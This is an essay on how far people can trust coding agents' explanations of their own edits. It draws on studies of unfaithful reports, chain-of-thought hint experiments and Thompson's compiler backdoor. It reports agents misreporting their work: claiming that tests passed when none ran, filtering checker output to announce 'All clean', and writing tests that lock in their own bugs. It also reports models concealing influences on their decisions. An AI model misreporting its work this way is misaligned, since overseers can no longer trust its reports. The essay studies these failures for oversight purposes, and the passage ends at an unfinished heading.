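# Trusting a model's explanation of code or documents it can also edit

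## What a model's explanation of its own edit can get wrong

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs a test, reads the output and edits again, continuing as needed. When it stops, it writes a message describing what it did. Coding agents have spread quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 128,018 active GitHub repositories, in which between 22% and 29% had traces of agent use by February 2026.

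Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, describe how people work with coding agents. A developer delegates a task, steps away, returns to a message, perhaps glances at the list of changed lines, and moves on. During the session, the agent writes a plan and a report, and the surrounding software logs each tool call. In the sessions they studied, the median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so people read the report rather than the log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, add that later agents also depend on these reports when they resume a job they have no memory of.

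Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent for a discount on orders of more than 100. The agent finds the pricing function and adds a condition:

    if total >= 100:

The agent wrote `>=`, which means "at least", instead of `>`, so an order of exactly 100 gets a discount that nobody asked for. The agent reported, "Orders over 100 now get the discount. All tests pass. I followed the existing convention." These sentences read smoothly together, but checking them would mean looking in three different places.

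### Claims about the artifact, the actions and the reasons

"Orders over 100 now get the discount" is a claim about the artifact, meaning the thing that the agent edited. The owner can check it by reading the condition or running the function on an order of exactly 100. Testing orders of 50 and 150 would not reveal the mistake, because both behave as the report says. The sentence is literally true, since an order of 101 does get the discount, but it misstates the rule because an order of exactly 100 also gets it, and readers will assume that it doesn't.

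Real reports contain similar errors. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The agent had made the edit, but the page's own search code still requested 100 results at a time, so the edit did not have the effect the agent described.

"All tests pass" is a claim about actions and their results, so it can be checked against the log. The log should contain a command that ran the tests, output showing that they passed, and no later edit that could have broken them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this exact sentence in a report whose log held twelve actions, all of them file reads or text searches, so no tests had run. Sometimes a check does run but establishes less than the agent claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran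 a code checker named Biome, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and then announced "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. In the shop example, a complete and successful test run would confirm the second sentence, but it would show the owner nothing about orders of exactly 100 unless one of the tests used that amount.

The remaining sentence, "I followed the existing convention", gives a reason for the edit. A reader can easily check the code for the convention, which exists if the shop already grants free shipping with `>=`. It is hard to check whether that convention led the model to write `>=`, because neither the code nor the log records the model's computation.

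A researcher can test indirectly whether the convention influenced the edit by changing the other thresholds in the shop's code to `>`, giving the agent the same request many times, and counting how often `>=` comes back. If it comes back as often as before, the convention probably had little influence. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give different outputs for identical input, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. A shift in the count might therefore come from the rewording rather than the convention.

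The other route is to look at the model's internals. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The model's explanation didn't match this mechanism, because it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The shop owner has no such tracing tool. Even in the researchers' hands, the method captured only a fraction of the computation on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words.

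### Accurate, supported, faithful, plausible

An explanation is *accurate* if it matches the artifact. A claim is *supported* if the log and other work records contain evidence for it. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its output, and *plausible* if it is convincing or resembles how a person would reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues define the last two terms similarly. Usage varies, though. Yang and colleagues call claims "unfaithful" if they are false or go beyond the agent's records, but "unsupported" is a less confusing word for this.

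A claim can be true even when the agent has no evidence for it. If the agent never ran the shop's tests, but they would all have passed, then "All tests pass" is true and the agent had no grounds for writing it. This is why Yang and colleagues do not treat a gap in the records as proof that a claim is false. A claim can also be supported by the records and still be wrong. A badly configured test program might skip the pricing tests and still print a success message, so the log would support the agent's false claim.

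An explanation's faithfulness is also independent of whether the work is any good. Suppose the agent had written, "I used `>=` because I took 'more than 100' to include 100", and this was the real cause. The code would still be wrong, but the owner would have a faithful explanation and would spot the error at once. Now suppose the agent gave its original explanation, and the convention exists and the new line follows it, but the model would have written `>=` anyway out of habits picked up in training. Everything the owner can check in the code would be correct, but the stated reason would not be the real one.

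Plausibility doesn't guarantee any of the other properties. All of the agent's sentences were plausible from the start, including the one that misstated the rule. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found a model's explanation for an incorrect answer persuasive.

### Confabulation

In psychology, confabulation is a sincere and plausible account given without access to the facts. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates the clinical sense with Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the front of his brain. Henry has been married for 30 years, but when someone asks how long, he answers four months. When they ask how he can already have four children, he explains that they are adopted. He believes what he tells them, so he isn't lying, but he has filled a gap with something that fits. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of grounding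 rather than its falsehood, because a person with no access to the evidence may still be right by accident.

Healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic study, presented to participants as a consumer survey, in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it had any effect.

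Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation work out what would be a sensible cause of such a choice and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. For example, they would credit a stocking's weave rather than its place on a table, because only the weave seems a sensible reason for liking it. If they are right, an outsider with the same ideas about sensible causes should give the same answers without having made the choice.

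Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment reported in the 1977 paper. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other participants never saw the application and guessed each detail's effect from a one-line description. The correlations between the two groups' answers ranged from .77 to .99. For intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to count, the raters' accounts correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For the other three qualities, the raters' accounts were almost unrelated to the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of inside knowledge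 only if it is more accurate than what an outside observer could have said.

The stocking study concedes that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that its results don't show that people could *never* report their reasons correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study concerns the causes of a decision, not the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the middle position that people may be able to report information that figured in their thinking without having access to the process that used it. These objections narrow the finding, but they don't do much to restore confidence in a plain answer to "why did you pick that one?", because that is a question about causes.

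A model that writes a report is in a position rather like the shopper's. It writes the report as it writes everything, by continuing the preceding text in a way its training makes likely. That text may include the request, the code and the output of its commands, but not a record of the computation that produced `>=`. When asked why it chose `>=`, the model therefore gives the kind of reason programmers usually give, such as "I followed the existing convention". Anthropic explains the addition example the same way, saying that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) calls this a structural analogue of confabulation, which seems suitably cautious because the comparison doesn't assume that the model believes anything.

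Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a test close to Nisbett and Wilson's observer test on language models. They measured how each model behaved in nine evaluations, covering such things as giving way to a user's pushback or lying under pressure, and asked it to predict its own rates. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated .24 with their actual behaviour. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated .28 with that behaviour, and other models' answers about *themselves* correlated .35. By Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 rule, these results give no sign that the models had inside knowledge, though they bear only indirectly on the shop's report because the models were predicting tendencies, not explaining a single edit.

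The comparison with the shopper fits an agent's claims about its reasons better than its claims about tests. Lack of access can usually explain a false claim about reasons. But an agent's commands and their results normally come back to it as text, so when it writes "All tests pass", it can often check, and lack of access doesn't always explain the error.

Bortolotti imagines two shoppers, Sylvia and Roberto, who both choose the pair of stockings on the right and say it was the brightest. Sylvia was mistaken about the stockings, but she did choose that pair because it looked brightest to her. Roberto chose it because of where it lay. Only Sylvia's explanation is faithful, but listening more closely would not reveal this because they use the same words.

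### When the explainer can also edit

A coding agent can change the thing it is explaining, along with most of what a reader would use to check the explanation. This is often useful. If the agent notices that its explanation doesn't match its code, it can replace `>=` with `>` to make the explanation accurate. But its edits can also make a wrong explanation look well supported.

The simplest case is a comment, a note in the code that people read and the computer ignores. If the agent puts "discount for orders over 100" above its faulty line, an owner who opens the file to check the report will see a comment that matches it, but the agent wrote both and based neither on the condition in the code. Comments can also mislead the next model to work on the file. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports experiments in which comments generated from buggy code didn't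 help repair models and sometimes hindered them, because the comments described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended.

Tests matter more, because people treat them as proof. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose the agent adds a test that expects an order of 100 to get the discount, perhaps because it misread the request the same way twice. The agent can then truthfully report that all tests pass, and the log will show it, but the code is still wrong. Anyone who later corrects the sign to `>` will see the test fail and may well put the error back.

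A test written after the code isn't necessarily bad, but it can end up recording what the code does instead of what the user wanted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 agent-made changes that touched tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the surviving test edits after the last necessary code edit, and in only 16.7% did it write any beforehand.

Deleting awkward tests looks like a smaller part of the problem, at least in work that people accepted. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project) from 391 Java projects. Those with agent involvement changed test code about as often as the rest, 60.1% against 59.4%. Among pull requests of equal size in the same project, those with agent involvement were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. So new tests generally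 most need a second look, and the ones agents write miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites for 165 applications from written specifications, then ran the suites on versions of each program that broke a single requirement. The strongest agent's suites caught just over half of those versions.

That leaves the log, which the agent does not write. But the agent chooses the commands that fill it and, as the filtered Biome output showed, can also choose how much of a result the log records.

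## Four views on how far to rely on the explanation

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make a change to a shared project, open the pull request and write the description for the maintainers. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 of these pull requests in open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, more than half of those without modification. The researchers say this automation saves developers effort but raises questions about how far to trust what the agent produces.

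A maintainer in this position, like the shop owner, has to decide how far to rely on the agent's explanation. Some people value it because the agent knows more about the work than anyone else. Others rely only on records that the agent did not write. Some want someone other than the agent to check the explanation, and some want explanations in a form that a computer can run. Few people hold only one of these views, but each view starts from a different idea of what makes an explanation count as evidence.

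### The author knows things that nobody else does

The case for listening to the author predates language models. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory, by which he meant the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with the world. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is and tell which of several workable changes fits the design.

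In Naur's first example, one group had written a good compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run), and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full annotated code and extensive written design discussion, but several of the additions it proposed would have wrecked the design. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives using facilities that the documentation already discussed at length.

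*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) applies a similar argument to coding agents. When a programmer or an agent saves a change to a project's history, the history keeps the edited lines but not the constraints and rejected options behind them. An agent still has much of this information in its context then, so Stetsenko proposes that it write it down under fixed labels. In one example, a fix for dropped login sessions comes with notes that a longer session would have broken a security policy and that nobody tested the case where the login service starts slowly. A reader could not recover either fact from the changed lines, whereas a plain summary of the change mostly repeats what the reader can already see there.

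Some experiments also suggest that models have some information about their own behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions, and does so better than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. This seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's results, but Blandfort and Pawar asked models about general tendencies, while Mayne and colleagues asked about particular decisions. Each decision was a choice between two answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so the result may not apply to an edit of several files. The result is also an average, and some explanations badly misled observers.

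METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers, can be useful even if it leaves out or misdescribes some steps. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing things down, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text, and an observer can learn from that. This is a good argument for reading an agent's working notes. It is a weaker argument for relying on the final report, because the agent writes the report after its last edit and would have made the same edit without it.

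*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating stated reasoning as a view into the model, and estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought do so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from experiments in which researchers slip a hint into a question. If the hint changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint. The reply argues that leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one, and that a short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. This seems right about omissions, but it doesn't help with an explanation like "I followed the existing convention", which names a cause that may be the wrong one.

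A case from Yang and colleagues is more troubling for someone deciding whether to accept a change. A user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables, and said this ensured the tables would exist before the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding every database command it received, because each one came in a block of text that began with a comment. The agent's explanation was false even though it had made the edit itself and could have examined the routine at any time.

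This case still gives some support to defenders of the author's account. The agent had said what its edit was supposed to achieve, so the user knew what to look for after the restart. When the user complained, the agent re-examined the routine and found the fault itself. The explanation was therefore useful as a statement to test and as the start of a conversation, which is close to what Naur recommended. Naur thought that nobody could write a theory down in full, and that newcomers had to work alongside the people who held it. But he also thought that only human beings could hold such a theory, so defenders can't simply assume that an agent has one.

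Comparing agents with an ideal human author would also be unfair. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 messages attached to developers' changes to agent instructions. On average, a message captured 63.4% of the kinds of change in the edit, and the messages included a goal more often than the need behind it. People often accept work based on incomplete messages, but they usually know something about the colleague who wrote them and can ask that person questions later.

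### Only the records count

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich base their argument on the source of each record. The process that produces an agent's edits also produces its report, but not its log. They point out that research on trust in automation has generally assumed that a designer chose what the operator sees, such as a display of the machine's confidence, and that the operator can use it to judge the machine. An agent's report doesn't fit this assumption because the agent being judged writes it.

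If the shop's agent misread the request, the mistake would affect its report as well as its code, so even a careful reading of the report would give the owner no independent sign of it. The log comes from a different source, so the owner can check the report against it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent strayed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. They do not infer any intent to mislead, but someone who read only the report would think the agent had followed its plan more closely than it did.

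Taken strictly, this means giving no weight to a claim unless a record supports it. The rule excludes even correct claims that lack such a record, but under it nobody needs to judge how honest or self-aware a model is.

Its weakness is that a log records actions, while readers mostly care about results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that claims like "the bug is fixed" are the ones readers most need to check and logs are least able to confirm. In the database case, a log would correctly show that the agent had added the calls. Yang and colleagues could not resolve about one in seven of their disputed claims because the available records did not establish the state of the work.

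Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that software should link each claim about a result to the action that verified it, and mark any claim that has no such action. The claim about the database tables would then have stayed marked until someone started the server and checked. They would still keep the report, but want readers to see it alongside the plan and the log.

Linking works only if the verifying action is a good test. If a test wrongly expects a discount on an order of exactly 100, the agent could link its claim to a real pass of that test, and the software would not mark the claim.

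### The author should not be the checker

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). People read a program's source code, but the machine runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. Thompson altered the Unix compiler so that it mistranslated the login program. The resulting binary accepted each user's proper password and also one that Thompson knew.

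Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration, so Thompson had to hide it. His method works because the compiler is written in the language it translates, so programmers use the old compiler to build each new one. Thompson first gave a harmless example. To teach a compiler that `\v` stands for a vertical tab, a programmer must once write the character's number, 11, in the source. After building that version, the programmer can replace the number with `\v`, because the compiler's binary now supplies the 11. Each new binary then gets the number from the previous one, although the source no longer contains it.

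A malicious alteration can survive in the same way. Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. After building this version once, he could delete both from the source. The corrupt binary would still compile clean compiler source into a corrupt compiler and clean login source into a corrupt login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who has to use untrusted tools. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) retells the story and adds that the victims did not notice even when they examined the binaries, because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler they used to read them.

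The shop owner faces a milder version of this, because the agent's comment and test may repeat the error in its code. It doesn't matter that Thompson planned an attack and the agent only misread a request. But unlike Thompson's victims, the owner can find the mistake in the source code by closely reading the line that contains the `>=`.

Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust statements about it. That advice is hard to apply to a model. David Wheeler, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a more practical answer:

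1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler and translate it with a second compiler that you trust.
2. Use the result to translate the same source again.
3. Compare the new binary with the suspect one.

If the two binaries match bit for bit, the source accurately represents the suspect binary. Comparing them after the first translation would not be enough, because two unaltered compilers can translate the same source differently. After the second translation, both binaries should come from compilers that follow the same source. The trusted compiler doesn't have to be better than the suspect one, but it must not contain the same hidden alteration.

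In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) similarly argue that a test is evidence about a program only if whoever decided the expected result did so independently of the program. They say a model that writes both the program and its tests may repeat its own misreading because it brings the same assumptions to each task, and because it generates each new word from the text before it, so faulty code already in the conversation influences the tests that follow. A fresh session removes the faulty code but not the assumptions. Even so, in their experiment, tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone exposed more faults than tests written after the code.

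This result is a problem for anyone who trusts the author because of the context it has. That context is valuable for recording which options the agent rejected, but it can harm judgments about whether the code is right.

The difficulty is finding a checker that is truly independent. Two models may share flaws learned from similar training data, and Konstantinou and colleagues did not test arrangements with several models. The same worry arose over compilers. Wheeler accepted that people must eventually trust some components, but argued that a separate check still increases confidence. Gadi Evron, in the mailing-list thread *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, called this "an endless process of trust", since the second system must be trusted too.

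Evron is right that no check ends the process, but a check can still be useful. If a model misreads one request in ten and a reviewer independently overlooks one misreading in ten, one job in a hundred gets through wrong. If the reviewer makes exactly the same misreadings as the model, the review catches none of them and the figure stays at one in ten. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere in between, so the value of a second opinion depends on how much their errors overlap with the model's.

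Separation also has a drawback. A reviewer who has seen only the code and the request may not know about the security policy in Stetsenko's example, and might recommend the longer login session that the agent had good reason to reject.

### An explanation should be something a machine can run

The agent's sentence about the discount was vague about an amount of exactly 100. A rule written for a computer has to cover that case, so the owner could ask for a rule such as "for every whole amount from 0 to 200, the discount applies if the amount is more than 100 and not otherwise". A short program could then try all 201 amounts and would report a failure at 100, without anyone having to judge whether the agent's explanation was convincing.

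Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, argue that explanations of bugs should be in a form that a computer can check. They describe how the lead developer of a public Microsoft project received a fix from an agent and asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" An agent could answer in fluent prose and be wrong, so their tool states the conditions under which a bug occurs as code, which a computer can run against a proposed fix. Such checks usually try many generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test tries a few that a programmer picked. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it requires specialised mathematics.

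A computer can check only whether the program satisfies the stated rule. If the agent also writes the rule, and writes "at least 100", the faulty code passes. Kang and colleagues report many incorrect fixes that passed. Often the bug report had described the faulty behaviour but not the correct behaviour, or the generated test checked only that an error had gone away.

They note that the program's existing tests would have caught some of these fixes. A more general defence is that an incomplete request will cause trouble for any checker, human or machine, but a precise rule lets the owner see what the agent thinks the request means. Objecting to "at least" in a one-line rule is much easier than auditing a whole program. However, the approach does not work for every kind of explanation. No ordinary test can check an agent's claim that it cut a paragraph from a letter "because it repeated the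 introduction", or that it followed a convention.

### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once people ask which claim they want to check. An agent's own account may be the only source for the constraints it worked under and the options it rejected. The log is the natural place to check whether a command ran. Checking whether the code does what the owner wanted requires an independent test or a rule that a computer can run.

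The shop owner could use all of these on one job. The agent would explain in its message that free shipping already uses `>=`, which is useful to know even if it didn't influence the edit. The owner could check the log to see whether the tests ran. A fresh session, given only the original request, would write a test for an order of exactly 100, and the owner would approve the one-line rule before a computer tried it on every amount. Stetsenko wants agents to explain more but concedes that written explanations do not solve the problem of trust, claiming only that they make trust easier to audit.

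The disagreement that remains is about what to do when nobody has time for all this. Someone who finds agents' accounts informative will accept a small change on the strength of a clear report. Someone who counts only records will treat the same report as no evidence until a logged check supports it. Extra checks use up time that people hoped to save by delegating the work, so the sensible choice depends on facts about models and their readers:

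- **Are stated reasons real?** If the reasons a model gives are not the ones that led to its edit, its notes on constraints and rejected options may be plausible inventions.
- **Are descriptions accurate?** A model could be wrong about its own reasons and still describe correctly what the code does, which may be all that a maintainer needs.
- **How often are reports false or incomplete?** A rare error might justify spot checks, while a common one would justify refusing any claim without a record behind it.
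- **Are errors shared?** The worth of a model's own tests, and of another model's review, depends on whether they go wrong in the same places as the code.
- **Do readers notice?** False explanations do less harm if the people reading them usually catch the mistake.
- **Do outside checks work?** An independent test or a runnable rule is worth its cost only if it catches mistakes that the author's account would have hidden, without rejecting too much good work.

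## Whether stated reasons reflect how the model decided

An agent's stated reasons for its actions are the hardest claims in its report to check, and researchers have mostly studied such claims on questions much simpler than coding. The usual method is the hint experiment, in which researchers plant a hint and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

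Young repeated the experiment with 498 exam questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. Across 10,276 changed answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. It acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the model's own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. The 35.5% figure is a concern for users of coding agents, because these agents spend most of a session building on their own earlier output.

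These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A convention already in the code is closer to a helpful hint.

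A shop owner reads the agent's message but usually not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words connected with the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5%. This probably overstates the gap, because the keywords included ones as common as "source" and "pattern", which long reasoning may contain by chance. The prompt also asked only for an answer, so the models had little reason to discuss influences. But users often have only the visible message. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, note that commercial models typically don't expose their raw reasoning.

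### Unstated influences without planted hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions without hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model said yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers suggest that a bias towards "yes" or "no" determined the answer and the model produced the argument afterwards. This happened in up to 13% of cases for some models, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These two models also left out most of Chen's hints, so omitting an influence seems much more common than arguing for contradictory answers, though this test only catches biases strong enough to produce a contradiction.

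Real decisions have influences that nobody planted. For *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that guesses which details might sway a model, adds or removes each one in many inputs, and checks whether the decisions change without the model citing that detail as a reason. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and mentioned religion in neither explanation. In the rejection it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

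Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in 12.4% of its responses. The influence was small, but someone reading the explanations would rarely have noticed it, because the debt was real and a sensible reason to cite. The owner has the same difficulty with an explanation like "I followed the existing convention".

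Asking the model for its opinion afterwards may not help either. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five code models usually recognised an incorrect instruction as wrong when asked to evaluate it, but followed it and made more errors when asked to write code under it. An agent could therefore follow an instruction in an edit and later criticise it sensibly in conversation.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

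Hint experiments only look for failures, and Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are swayed by hints less often, which leaves less to measure. They propose a test that explanations can pass, in which an explanation is faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

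The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question, the answer and a similar new question. It predicts how the first model will answer the new one.
3. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The researchers put the new question to the first model and score both predictions.

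Simply counting the extra correct predictions would be unfair to a model that was easy to predict anyway, because it leaves the explanation little to add. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

    gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without)
           / (1 - accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative number means they made the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, observers got 1,450 of 2,000 predictions right without explanations (72.50%) and 1,641 right with them (82.05%). The explanations added 191 correct predictions out of a possible 550, a gain of about 0.35.

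The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used five observers. It took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and whether an employee would quit, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about who should die in a traffic accident. In the first six, each new question was a real record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features.

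Every model's explanations helped on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a fairly small Gemma model, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both at 28.4%. Size stopped mattering once a model was moderately capable. In the Qwen family, the text written for users helped more than the raw reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long, which made the useful parts harder to find. This is a reason not to read too much into Young's keyword comparison, since a model that leaves an influence out of a bare answer may still describe its usual criteria fairly well when asked.

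However, much of the benefit did not depend on inside knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the gain from a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points larger than the gain from an outsider's. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, most of the 35.9% gain isn't evidence of such knowledge, because an outsider's explanation did nearly as well.

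The observers' own habits also contributed to the improvement. Without explanations, they often predicted a change of answer when none occurred, and explanations roughly halved that error for most of them. Observers that were more accurate without explanations gained less from them. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%. A developer who already knows an agent's habits might likewise learn less from its explanations than a newcomer.

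Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the model's behavior wrongly after reading it. This happened about 7% of the time for the leading models and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. These figures may include cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway, but at least one explanation was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it broke that principle by swerving into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

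The average gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Explanations from one Gemma model scored minus 30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore them. Like "I followed the existing convention," GPT-5.2's explanation cites a general rule that fits the case at hand. Checking whether the model applies that rule consistently requires a second case. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the test to free text, which would include code and edited documents, remains an open problem.

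### Why changing the input is an imperfect test

All these experiments change what a model reads and watch what happens to its output. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such perturbation tests suit language models badly, because they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg described in 2020:

- **Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.** Yet models that perform equally well can give quite different explanations, and even a single model can change both its answer and its explanation between runs.
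- **A model decides similar cases alike only if its reasoning is alike.** What looks similar to a person may not be similar to a model, whose answer can change with spacing or capital letters. Merely asking for an explanation can lower accuracy, so the request may alter the decision it is meant to explain.
- **Each part of the input contributes separately, so removing a part reveals its importance.** A model may instead answer from what it learned in training. Some models still label the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment.

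Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the sentiment result can be evidence of unfaithfulness if the model cited the missing words to explain its answer. They add that altered inputs can be so unnatural that a model refuses to answer, or can contain accidental patterns that it exploits. Mayne and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using real records and changing more than one feature at a time, but their method still depends on the model treating similar cases consistently.

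Because results vary between runs, a researcher would also need many runs to detect any effect of changing the shop's other thresholds to `>`. If the model wrote `>=` in 14 of 20 runs before the change and 11 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs of each version, 280 against 220 would be convincing evidence that the change had some effect. The researcher would still need a third set of runs with an irrelevant change, such as a renamed variable, to rule out ordinary sensitivity to wording.

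Even a clear result would show only a tendency. If the convention raises the chance of `>=` from 55% to 70%, it influences the agent, but the agent would often have written `>=` anyway, and nobody can tell whether the convention made the difference in the run that produced the owner's code. "I followed the existing convention" is therefore too definite an explanation. Mayne and colleagues say that a perfectly faithful explanation would report this uncertainty, and that they never saw a model do so.

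Inconsistency doesn't account for most of the failures, though. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew each model's most common answer. The observer would have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for the models' explanations.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should also ask whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps someone make a better decision. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than a faithful account of its reasoning. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion, since people can evaluate an argument without knowing why it was made. Whether a stated reason needs to be faithful depends on how someone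 will use it.

### When a wrong reason does harm

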